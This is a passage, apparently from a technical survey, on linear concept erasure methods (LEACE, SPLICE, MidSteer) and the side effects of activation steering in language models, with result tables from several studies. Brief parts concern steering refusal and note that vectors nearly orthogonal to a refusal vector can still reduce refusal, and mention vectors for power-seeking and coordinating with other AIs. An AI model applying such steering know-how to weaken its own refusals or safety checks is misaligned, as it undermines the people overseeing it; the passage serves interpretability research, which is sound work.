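| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.57 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.17 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

In LLaMA 7B, erasing part of speech with LEACE raised the loss by 1.04 bits. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. Some of the increase must come from losing the concept, because grammar helps to predict the next word. The rest comes from damage to the model's other computations.

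The random control doesn't separate the two, because it matches only the rank of the edit and probably removed much less of each activation than LEACE did. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) erased negation, sentiment and entailment from single layers of BERT, using a control that also matched the amount removed. At layer 11, erasing negation shrank the distances between the activations of contrasting sentences by 9.9%, while random erasure hardly changed them. The direction of the edit therefore mattered there even when the size was the same, but nobody has run this control on a fully scrubbed model.

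SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits, while LEACE removed the same linear information and raised it by 1.04 bits, so at least 1.51 bits of SAL's increase were avoidable. Some of that excess may come from SAL's missing constant, since a similar omission appears to explain why the RWKV model produced nonsense after directional ablation. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the constant from that of LEACE's oblique projection.

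LEACE clearly damaged some of the Pythia models. Predicting from token frequencies alone, without context, would raise Pythia 6.9B's loss from 0.64 to 2.66 bits, but LEACE raised it to 3.57. Losing part of speech can't raise the loss more than losing all context, so at least 0.91 of the 2.93 added bits are damage beyond the erasure of part of speech. Pythia 12B also ended up worse than predictions from token frequencies, at 3.20 bits. LLaMA 7B's loss stayed well below that level, so this argument gives no minimum for its damage.

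Other results suggest that models do use the erased concept. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT with LEACE, accuracy fell by 68 points for determiners such as "the", by 60 for conjunctions and by 50 for pronouns, but it did not fall for nouns or verbs. General damage to the model should have lowered accuracy on nouns and verbs too, while losing grammatical information should mostly harm the words that grammar determines. The samples look small, though, since every figure for conjunctions is a multiple of 20 points.

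Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the edited model the correct grammatical labels. Accuracy then reached about 97% after LEACE and between 87% and 97% after INLP. If an edit had destroyed much else, the labels should not have been enough to restore performance. But 97% is higher than the unedited model's 94%, so the labels helped more than the edit had hurt, which could hide some damage.

Both effects therefore probably contribute to the increase in LLaMA 7B's loss, in unknown proportions. Training the scrubbed model further would help separate them, because later layers could adapt to the unfamiliar activations but could not recover lost information. However, the model might also learn to encode part of speech in a nonlinear form that LEACE doesn't remove, a risk that Belrose and colleagues raise for any training under such constraints.

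### From erasing a concept to switching it

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that directional ablation along the difference in means is the same edit as LEACE when activations have mean zero and are white (all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated). Real activations don't meet these conditions, so ablation is LEACE without its corrections for the mean and for correlated features. The proof covers removing a component, but not adding a fixed vector.

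The same approach can replace one concept with its opposite. The simple way is to reflect the activation by subtracting its component along the concept direction twice. In the two-coordinate example, this turns x₁ into −x₁, a mean squared change of 4. LEACE-Switch instead finds the smallest affine edit that reverses the sign of the covariance with the concept. It turns x₁ into 0.8x₂ − 0.6z, a mean squared change of 1.44.

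Both edits work in two directions. If they turn horses into motorcycles, they also turn motorcycles into horses. MidSteer is a one-way version, which requires the edited activations to covary with the source concept as the original ones did with the target:

Cov(x′, z₁) = Cov(x, z₂)

Here z₁ marks the source and z₂ the target. Let a₁ and a₂ be the whitened covariances with z₁ and z₂. The smallest affine edit that meets the requirement changes a whitened activation h to

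h′ = h + (a₂ − a₁)(a₁·h) / ‖a₁‖²

The edit doesn't change an activation with no component along a₁, so it barely changes the activations for motorcycles as long as a₁·h is near zero for them. If the second concept never varies, a₂ is zero and the edit becomes LEACE.

Gaintseva and colleagues used the three methods to turn horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL. The table shows how well the images matched the word "motorcycle" and how far the images for two other prompts moved from the originals. Lower is better in the last two columns.

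| Edit | Match, asked for a horse | Match, asked for a motorcycle | Change in cow images | Change in legislator images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – |
| Reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 | 42.7 | 24.6 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 23.9 | 27.2 |

The three methods had almost the same effect on the target (first column), so their side effects can be compared directly. Correcting for covariance greatly reduced the change in cows, which resemble horses, but slightly increased the change in legislators. MidSteer was the only method that left motorcycles alone.

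On Llama 2 7B, the researchers tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness. At the higher of two strengths, MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, and LEACE-Switch lowered it to 0.346. The reflection method raised it to 0.380 and reduced a score for preserving four unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11. With MidSteer, the preservation score was 8.48. MidSteer did not raise the helpfulness score, which stayed at 0.117.

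### When the concept is tied to something useful

LEACE keeps the change small, but it doesn't account for what information the model needs. SPLICE, a method introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025), adds the condition that erasing the concept must leave the activations' covariance with a chosen task label unchanged.

Suppose the task in the two-coordinate example is to predict y = x₂ + z/3. The covariances of x₁ and x₂ with y are both 1. LEACE lowers the covariance of x₁ with y to 0.8. SPLICE sets x₁ to x₂, which restores that covariance to 1 and still removes z. The mean squared change is 0.40 with SPLICE, compared with 0.36 with LEACE.

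Holsteg and colleagues also prove that these edits are equivalent for a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on its weights. Orthogonal projection leaves (0, x₂), LEACE leaves (0.8x₂, x₂) and SPLICE leaves (x₂, x₂). All three depend only on x₂, so a retrained classifier makes the same predictions from each. The choice of edit matters for components that stay fixed, such as the later layers of a language model that isn't retrained.

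They tested this at the last layer of three Llama models by erasing gender stereotypes about professions while trying to keep factual gender, as in "waitress". The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" are multiplied for each one-point increase in a stereotype score and in a factual score, so a value of 1 means no influence.

| Edit | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
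|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three edits removed the influence of stereotypes and slightly reversed it. LEACE kept more of the factual influence than SAL did, and SPLICE kept the most. But in Llama 2 7B, SPLICE increased the factual influence by about half, which is also a side effect, so preserving a covariance doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same. Holsteg and colleagues add that the method sometimes fails in middle layers, where most steering takes place.

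Some conflicts are unavoidable. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied chest X-rays in which 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, whether or not they have a tube. It then averages 0.88 for patients with tubes and 0.11 for those without, so the score contains information about the tube.

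An edit that erases the tube has to make these averages equal. If it keeps the same gap between sick and healthy patients, it must lower the scores of tube patients by 0.77 relative to the others. A sick patient with a tube then scores 0.23, close to the 0 of a healthy patient without one. The tube also remains detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, because those with a tube now score 0.77 lower than those without.

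He and colleagues prove that this holds generally. When a concept and a task are statistically associated, no edit, including SPLICE, can erase the concept both overall and within each task category while keeping a linear signal for the task. The proof holds for any number of features or dimensions, so these side effects don't depend on superposition. Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, erases the concept only within each category and leaves whatever the task label implies about it. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE, with similar leakage within each diagnosis.

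Exact erasure can also remove too much when the "concept" is a long list of measurements. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four features that correlate with such a list at 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. LEACE deletes all four, because even a weak correlation lets a linear classifier do slightly better than chance. The paper's method deletes only directions above a chosen correlation, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep the last two. This removes less information but gives up the guarantee of exact erasure.

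Erasing one feature may also damage another that lies along the same line. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained small networks to store 16 features in four dimensions, where features A and B had exactly opposite directions. Erasing B with LEACE reduced its detection from 0.853 to 0.502, where 0.5 is chance, but more than doubled the error in reconstructing A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440.

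When the overlap ρ is below 1, an oblique edit can remove B's contribution and preserve A's exactly. Samanta and colleagues prove that such an edit must lengthen some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is 1.005 for an overlap of 0.1, 1.15 for 0.5 and 7.1 for 0.99. Protecting one feature therefore requires little lengthening unless the two directions nearly coincide. The calculation covers a single pair, and each further protected feature adds a constraint.

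Lengthening also caused trouble in practice, because scrubbing with LEACE at some layers of some models made the activations grow until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by averaging the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection where necessary. The average still erases the concept because both matrices map c to zero.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups of activations can have equal averages and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a coordinate is 3 or −3 when a concept is present and 1 or −1 when it is absent, with equal chances of either sign. Its average is zero in both groups, so LEACE changes nothing, but its square is 9 when the concept is present and 1 when it is absent. A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so they could use this difference.

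In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) try to remove these traces by matching the whole distribution of activations between groups, not just the average. Their method learns an orthogonal projection and can use LEACE as a first stage. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of everything else. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated.

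Erasing a concept and changing a model's behaviour are also separate outcomes. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested a filter that shrinks the activations along a concept's directions instead of deleting them. New linear classifiers detected the concepts exactly as well as before, with a balanced accuracy of 0.893, because larger weights could compensate for the shrinking. A model's later layers are fixed and can't compensate this way, so a filter that erases nothing may still change the output. Samanta and colleagues trained their small networks to stop reporting B without changing how the networks stored it. A's error did not rise, but restoring a single constant brought B's detection back from 0.505 to 0.815.

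LEACE's guarantee applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. For a strong concept, He and colleagues show that the squared difference in means that remains on new data grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. With 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix that LEACE estimates has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Belrose and colleagues used about 4 million tokens to fit their erasers, and Gaintseva and colleagues estimated the covariance from 50,000 examples. Estimating only a difference in means takes far fewer examples.

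This may be one reason why using LEACE in affine concept editing often made steering worse in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. Another may be that affine concept editing is meant to give the refusal coordinate the same value on every input, whereas LEACE lets it vary with correlated features, as x₁ still varies with x₂ in the example. A later layer that uses the coordinate directly would then still respond differently to different prompts, even though no linear classifier could detect the concept.

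## Do the side effects follow the overlap between directions?

If overlapping directions cause side effects, the overlap between two steering vectors should predict how much steering one behaviour changes the other. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors after rescaling both to length 1. Raj found a rank correlation of 0.29 between overlap and side effects, but tested only seven behaviours, while a later study used 67.

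### Steering 67 behaviours one at a time

For *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B towards 67 behaviours, such as asking for clarification, using analogies and detecting harmful intent. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it to every token at one middle layer. They tested each vector on 96 prompts at five strengths, with four answers per prompt at each strength, giving about 128,000 answers per model. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

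Ong and colleagues put the results in a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each entry is the change in the measured score between the lowest and highest steering strengths that left the text intact. They kept a row only if the vector reliably changed the behaviour it was meant to steer, which left 52 rows for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

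Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant side effect, which is 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9. The vector for explaining policies clearly had one of the largest effects, raising initiative by 1.09 points. Random directions had almost no effect, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, although this control covered few cases. Since a random direction overlaps slightly with almost every feature, slight overlap alone seems to have little effect on behaviour.

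The side effects were also far from independent. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each matrix, forming an axis from short, minimal answers to longer ones with more initiative, examples and explanation. The more a vector lengthened the answers, the further it pushed them along this axis (rank correlation of at least 0.93). The axis remained when Ong and colleagues corrected the scores for length, so the judge was not simply giving longer answers higher scores. It also isn't built into the definitions of the behaviours, because the main pattern in unsteered answers accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance.

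The steering vectors may all contain a common component for elaboration, which would make this a case of contamination. Subtracting this component from every vector and steering again would test that. But a shared axis in behaviour does not require a shared direction in the activations. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference, with vectors whose cosines were at most 0.086, and the traits still changed together along one axis of agency. Also, 43% to 50% of the significant side effects in the larger study come mostly from something other than the elaboration axis.

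A weakness of the cross-effect matrix is its reliance on a judge model. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but when one of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two agreed well enough to meet the researchers' target on only four. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than any single entry.

### How well cosine similarity predicts them

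Cosine similarity between the steering vectors explained 6% of the variance in the side effects for Gemma 3 4B, 1% for Gemma 3 12B and 19% for Qwen. Ong and colleagues also tried several corrected versions of this measure, such as one that whitens the vectors first. The best version for each model explained 19% to 23%, but they picked it after seeing the results.

The cosine with a refusal vector was no better as a safety check. Across the steered behaviours, its correlation with the measured change in refusal was between −0.10 and −0.02. So a vector nearly orthogonal to the refusal vector can still make a model refuse less.

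Individual pairs can fit the overlap account. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a cosine of 0.60, and steering towards nervousness also changed carelessness, though by less. But the cosine between the vectors for two behaviours can change from layer to layer. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the vectors for two tones of voice could be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Choosing a different layer therefore changes which behaviours overlap, but doesn't remove the overlap in general.

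A more basic problem is that the side effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Noise explains few of these cases. A stricter test confirmed all 39 such pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 89 of the 90 it could check in Gemma 3 12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

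Cosine similarity, like any other measure of how similar two steering vectors are, is symmetric, so it can't correctly predict both effects in a pair when they have opposite signs. It could still partly predict the effects in pairs with matching signs, which made up 74% to 82% of the total, well above the half or so expected if the effects were unrelated.

### What asymmetry does and does not rule out

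Asymmetric side effects are a problem for the simplest account of superposition. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the network stores each feature and reads it back along the same direction. If directions a and b have a positive dot product, adding a can only raise b's output, and adding b can only raise a's. The two effects therefore cannot have opposite signs, even with the ReLU.

In a language model, the direction that steers a behaviour (its write direction, v) can differ from the direction along which later layers detect it (its read direction, r). Steering towards A then changes B in proportion to v_A·r_B, while steering towards B changes A in proportion to v_B·r_A. These are different dot products, so they can have different signs.

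Suppose the write directions, used as steering vectors, are v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), and the read directions are r_A = (1, −0.5) and r_B = (0.5, 1). Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1 per unit, but steering towards A also raises B by 0.5, and steering towards B lowers A by 0.5. These side effects occur even though the two steering vectors have a cosine of zero and the read directions are also orthogonal. The interference comes entirely from the overlap between each behaviour's write direction and the other's read direction.

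Contaminated vectors can produce the same side effects without any overlap between features. Suppose the model reads and writes A along (1, 0) and B along (0, 1), but the training examples for A also contain some B, and those for B contain less A than usual. The estimated steering vectors might then be (1, 0.5) for A and (−0.5, 1) for B. Although these vectors are orthogonal, steering with the first again raises B by 0.5, and steering with the second again lowers A by 0.5.

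Opposite-signed effects therefore rule out predictions based only on similarity between steering vectors, but they are compatible with superposition, contamination and learned associations. A side effect may also depend on more than one dot product, because the later layers are nonlinear and the steered text becomes part of the model's input.

### Forecasting a side effect before steering

The forecasting method in the same study treats write and read directions separately. It uses only unsteered text and has four steps:

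1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers and have the judge score them on all 67 behaviours.
2. For each behaviour, fit a direction r that predicts its score from the activations four or five layers after the steering layer.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts these later activations from the activations at the steering layer.
4. For a steering vector v, predict the side effect on each behaviour as (Wv)·r.

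W estimates what the push has become when it reaches the later layer. Leaving W out gives v·r, which directly tests the overlap between write and read directions. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for a steered behaviour whose results the method had not used.

| Predictor | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
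| Cosine after whitening | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| v·r | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| (Wv)·r | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Measured change in activations, with the same r | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Measured change in activations, with r refitted | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Highest score that measurement noise allows | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Write–read overlap predicted the side effects better than the plain cosine in the two Gemma models, and adding W improved the predictions in all three models. The predictions are still much less accurate than the noise would allow. Replacing Wv with the real change in activations clearly raised the score only in Gemma 3 12B, so W is not the main source of error.

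Most of the error comes from the read direction r. When Ong and colleagues refitted each read direction to the measured side effects of the other steering vectors, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. When they shuffled the labels of the steered behaviours before refitting, the correlation was at most 0.23. The direction that best detects a behaviour in ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to which steering vectors change that behaviour. Arad and colleagues found a similar difference between SAE features that detect something in the text and those that change the output.

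The refitted result suggests that much of the pattern of side effects is linear, meaning that each behaviour has some direction and a vector changes the behaviour by pushing along it. It does not show that a shortage of dimensions causes these directions to overlap. If the model has learned that initiative and examples go together, a read direction for examples would respond to initiative too. The side effects also have only about five effective dimensions, so the refitted directions may mostly capture a few broad axes such as elaboration.

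The method predicts the sign of a side effect better than its size. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine was right 66% to 75% of the time on its own top tenth, a difference within the margin of error. Listing the behaviours that usually change most, regardless of the steering vector, worked better than the method for finding the largest side effects. The behaviour being measured explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of the effects, while the behaviour being steered explained 5% to 15%.

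### Overlap that reflects meaning

Cosine similarity predicts side effects much better for the meanings of single words. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) studies the embedding matrix, which gives each token its vector before the first layer. It defines 28 directions, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard, each from ten pairs of opposites. It then compares the positions of 301 words along these directions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people.

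The positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Scales that correlated in the survey also had overlapping directions in the model. In Gemma 3 12B, the cosine between two scales' directions correlated at 0.76 with the scales' correlation in the survey. Many cosines were between 0.1 and 0.3. Random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so chance alone would not produce so many overlaps of this size.

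To test the effect of the overlap, Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's embedding along one direction and then asked the model about the same word on a second direction. For example, they might move "winter" toward "beautiful" and then ask whether the model associates it more with "kind" or "cruel". Each move was 35% of the embedding's length, and they rescaled the result to the original length. Side effects grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. In the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the move changed the model's answer by an average of 10 percentage points for the most aligned pairs. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions had smaller effects with the same pattern, as did several Llama and Qwen models.

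They conclude that the overlap reflects relations between meanings rather than the random packing of unrelated features. As further evidence, they report that whitening the embeddings lowered the match with human ratings by about 20%. Whitening makes the directions more nearly orthogonal and is known to reduce side effects. But if people who call something kind usually also think it good, a direction for kindness that is orthogonal to the one for goodness represents the word less accurately.

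The way the directions were built weakens this conclusion somewhat. "Kind" and "cruel" differ in pleasantness as well as kindness, and "beautiful" and "ugly" differ in pleasantness as well as beauty. Averaging ten such pairs keeps whatever the pairs have in common, so the kindness and beauty directions could overlap because both include pleasantness, even if the model also has a separate direction for kindness alone. The experiment shows that cosine predicts side effects for these directions, but not whether every direction for kindness would have the same side effects.

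In the 67-behaviour study, similarity in meaning poorly predicted side effects between whole behaviours. The similarity of two behaviours' written definitions had a rank correlation of 0.07 to 0.10 with the side effects. Behaviours that almost never occurred together in ordinary answers were no more likely than others to affect each other.

The two studies also edited the models differently. Kozlowski and colleagues changed one word's embedding before the first layer and asked the model about that word, so the overlap was between properties of a single input. Ong and colleagues shifted the activations of every token at a middle layer and scored whole answers. By a middle layer, the model has computed much more from its input, and each token it writes under the edit affects the ones that follow. Overlap in the embeddings may therefore predict side effects well for the first kind of edit but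 poorly for the second.

### Predicting the side effects of SAE features

An SAE provides thousands of directions without using contrasting examples, so contamination by badly matched examples is less of a concern. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) added the decoder vectors of 300 features, one at a time, in each of four models. It measured side effects by counting the features in a later layer's SAE that changed by more than 0.05.

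Duan explains the expected result with a first-order approximation. If you add α times a decoder vector d to an activation x, the value of a later feature j changes by about

α gⱼ(x)·d

where gⱼ(x) is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to x raises feature j fastest. This is again a dot product between what the edit writes and what something else reads. The difference is that the read direction depends on x, so the same vector can have different side effects in different texts.

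In some models, a vector's effect differed a great deal from text to text. Duan compared each vector's effect on the output logits in each text with its average effect over all texts. For randomly or deliberately chosen features, the absolute cosine between the two was about 0.8 or higher in Pythia 70M, a very small model, but about 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. A single number for the overlap between two vectors can't describe an effect that changes this much with the text.

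Duan then tried to predict the side effects from statistics computed before steering. "Geometry" in the table includes the lengths of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors and how close its decoder vector is to its neighbours. The full set also includes which other features tend to be active at the same time and how strongly the decoder vector promotes particular tokens. The table shows rank correlations with the number of later features disturbed.

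| Model | Geometry only | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.63 |

In GPT-2 small, the best single predictor was how crowded the decoder vector's neighbourhood was (0.47), as the overlap account predicts. In Pythia, geometry was almost useless as a predictor. The best predictor there was the total size of the vector's direct effect on the logits, which was also the best predictor in Llama (0.46).

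These correlations partly reflect the size of the edit. Duan added one unit of each decoder vector, so longer vectors made larger edits, and in Llama the vector's length correlated at 0.73 with the size of the effect. A fairer test used new features and new texts, matched the groups on expected effect, and divided the number of disturbed features by the actual effect. In Llama, the features that the full set of predictors classed as clean then had 26% fewer side effects per unit of effect than those classed as messy (0.209 against 0.281). With geometry alone, the gap was smaller and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. In GPT-2, features chosen by geometry had 13% fewer side effects, but this difference was significant only under the more lenient of two corrections.

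Crowding is also an ambiguous sign of interference. SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, so a crowded feature may mostly disturb other features for the same concept. Counting disturbed features doesn't distinguish these from features for unrelated concepts.

Artificial activations avoid this ambiguity because the researchers know the true features. Bhattarai and Alhanai used a simulation to measure the separation between the two groups of examples, which tracks the quality of the vector. The separation was unrelated to the maximum overlap among features, but it fell as more features were active at once (rank correlation −0.33). More active features may therefore make the vector worse by adding noise to the two groups' averages. The simulation is only limited evidence against an effect of overlap, because the maximum is taken over all pairs of features, and the most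 similar pair will usually not include the feature being steered.

### Making the vectors orthogonal

A more direct test is to remove the overlap between steering vectors and check whether the side effects disappear. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tried this in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* with vectors for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Some pairs of the original vectors had cosine similarities above 0.5. They replaced the five vectors with five exactly orthogonal ones that were as close as possible to the originals.

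They steered each of five traits up and down, and a judge rated all five from 1 to 5. The target effect is the difference in the steered trait's rating between steering up and steering down, and the side effect is the largest absolute difference in any other trait's rating. The table averages both over the five steered traits.

| Vectors | Llama 3 8B, target | Llama 3 8B, side effect | Ministral 8B, target | Ministral 8B, side effect |
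|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Orthogonal | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Removing the overlap made steering slightly more selective. The largest side effects fell by about 7% in Llama and 15% in Ministral, while the target effect stayed almost the same. With the orthogonal vectors, steering Llama towards openness still raised extraversion by 3.0 points, compared with 2.9 for openness itself.

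This may be partly because making vectors orthogonal to one another doesn't remove what they have in common. Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness mostly changed together, while neuroticism changed in the opposite direction. Suppose all five traits depend partly on one shared direction s, which lies in the space spanned by the five vectors. If the vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.5 (counting neuroticism in reverse), each has a cosine of 0.77 with s. For five orthogonal vectors in the same space, the squared cosines with s must add up to 1, so if they share it equally, each still has a cosine of 0.45. Steering with any of them at the same strength would then still move the activations more than half as far along s as before. Removing s from all five vectors would be a better test.

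Strong steering may also have hidden some of the improvement. Two ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4, and many of the differences were already near 3. If a trait's two ratings are close to opposite ends of the scale, a weaker push on the trait may barely change them. Repeating the test at lower strengths would show whether the side effects fall further.

Bhandari and colleagues also report that fluency fell, for example from 4.9 to 3.8 when they steered towards extraversion. They attribute this to the loss of shared components that fluent text needs. But the fluency figures for the original vectors come from an earlier paper, and fluency also fell with a milder method that left the vectors much closer to the originals. Some other difference between the experiments could be responsible.

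*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compared three sets of traits in three model families and similarly found that removing the overlap barely changed behaviour. Its Big Five vectors were already nearly orthogonal, unlike those of Bhandari and colleagues, so the overlap between two traits depends on how researchers construct the vectors.

The couplings that Hahm and colleagues trained into a model persisted in a stricter test, when they subtracted the second trait's whole direction from the first trait's vector. The reduced vector still produced the first trait, so the subtraction had not disabled the vector. All these experiments changed only the edit and left the overlap between the model's own features as it was, whereas retraining a model to have more nearly orthogonal features changes the representation itself.

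Two other papers report larger gains when steering several traits at once. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered pairs of traits in Llama 2 7B. The vectors for one such pair, seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, had a cosine of 0.87. They fixed the steering strength for one trait, varied it for the other, and measured the standard deviation of the first trait's score. The table averages this standard deviation over ten comparisons between strongly overlapping traits.

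| Method | Movement in the first trait |
|---|---|
| Add both vectors | 1.51 |
| Set both coordinates, measured trait first | 0.98 |
| Set both coordinates, measured trait last | 0.36 |
| Set both coordinates after orthogonalising | 0.83 |

Most of the gain comes from setting each coordinate to a value instead of adding to it. Without orthogonalising, the average over the two orders is 0.67, lower than 0.83. Orthogonalising makes the order irrelevant but doesn't reduce the average interference. Setting the coordinates also helped traits that barely overlapped. For wealth-seeking and short-sightedness, whose directions have a cosine of 0.03, the movement in wealth-seeking fell from 0.57 to about 0.22 with or without orthogonalising.

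Some interference remains because the method calculates better amounts to add but still uses the same overlapping steering vectors. Ogasawara and colleagues express the activation in coordinates where each steering vector has its own axis, change one coordinate, and convert back. In the original space, changing coordinate j adds a multiple of the original steering vector j.

The full method can still improve the trade-off between reducing sycophancy and preserving warmth. Steering the model away from sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0, but also lowered its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding a warmth vector as well gave scores of 51.5 for sycophancy and 30.0 for warmth. The full method gave the same sycophancy score with a warmth score of 43.0, which is still well below the original 61.5.

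Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, instead trained their vectors in sequence. Each vector comes from a linear classifier for one trait. They trained every classifier after the first on a mix of ordinary activations and activations shifted by random amounts along the earlier vectors. This trains the classifier to ignore the earlier vectors' directions, and the resulting vectors overlapped much less.

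The vectors were tested in an attempt to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time, with each trait scored from 1 to 5.

| Vectors | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 10.0 |
| Trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.2 |
| Trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.5 |

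Training in sequence changed all three traits more and damaged the text less, but the gain may not come from reducing overlap. The later vectors were also trained on activations like those present during steering, which may be why they work better. Hoppe and colleagues attribute the failure of separately trained vectors to the shift in activations between training and steering. Training the vectors on the shifted activations and then restoring their original overlap would separate the two explanations.

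## How much interference does packing many features into few dimensions force?

Using orthogonal steering vectors doesn't change the overlap between the model's own features, which has a geometric minimum when there are more features than dimensions. But this minimum applies to readouts, and changing a readout doesn't necessarily change what the model writes.

### When readers can cancel the overlap

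Two overlapping features don't have to interfere, because a later layer can read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with features for "cat" and "happy". Suppose the cat feature has the direction (1, 0) and the happy feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), an overlap of 0.6. A layer can read "cat" along (1, −0.75) and "happy" along (0, 1.25). Each reading direction gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other. Adding 8 units of the cat feature then raises the cat reading by 8 and leaves the happy reading unchanged.

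This works only if the steering vector is the feature's direction. Steering along the cat reader instead raises the cat reading by 1.56 per unit and lowers the happy reading by 0.94. The weights of a linear classifier approximate a reader, so steering with them can cause interference that the model's geometry doesn't force.

For the general case, let the n columns of W be the feature directions in d dimensions, and let the columns of R be the readers. The entry of RᵀW in row i and column j is the response of reader i to one unit of feature j, so no interference means that RᵀW is the identity matrix. If the directions are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the readers

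R = W(WᵀW)⁻¹

achieve this, however much the features overlap. They pay for it in sensitivity to noise, since they get longer as the directions get closer together.

With more features than dimensions, no set of linear readers can read every feature without interference from the others. At least one feature's direction is a weighted sum of the other features' directions, so a reader that gives 0 for all the others must also give 0 for that feature.

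### The Welch bound

The Welch bound gives the minimum overlap when every direction has length 1. As Shi and colleagues state it, the squared overlaps of all ordered pairs of different features add up to at least

n(n − d)/d

The proof starts from the fact that the squared entries of WᵀW add up to the sum of its squared eigenvalues. At most d of these eigenvalues are nonzero, and they add up to n, so the sum of their squares is at least n²/d, reached when d of them equal n/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves the bound, n²/d − n.

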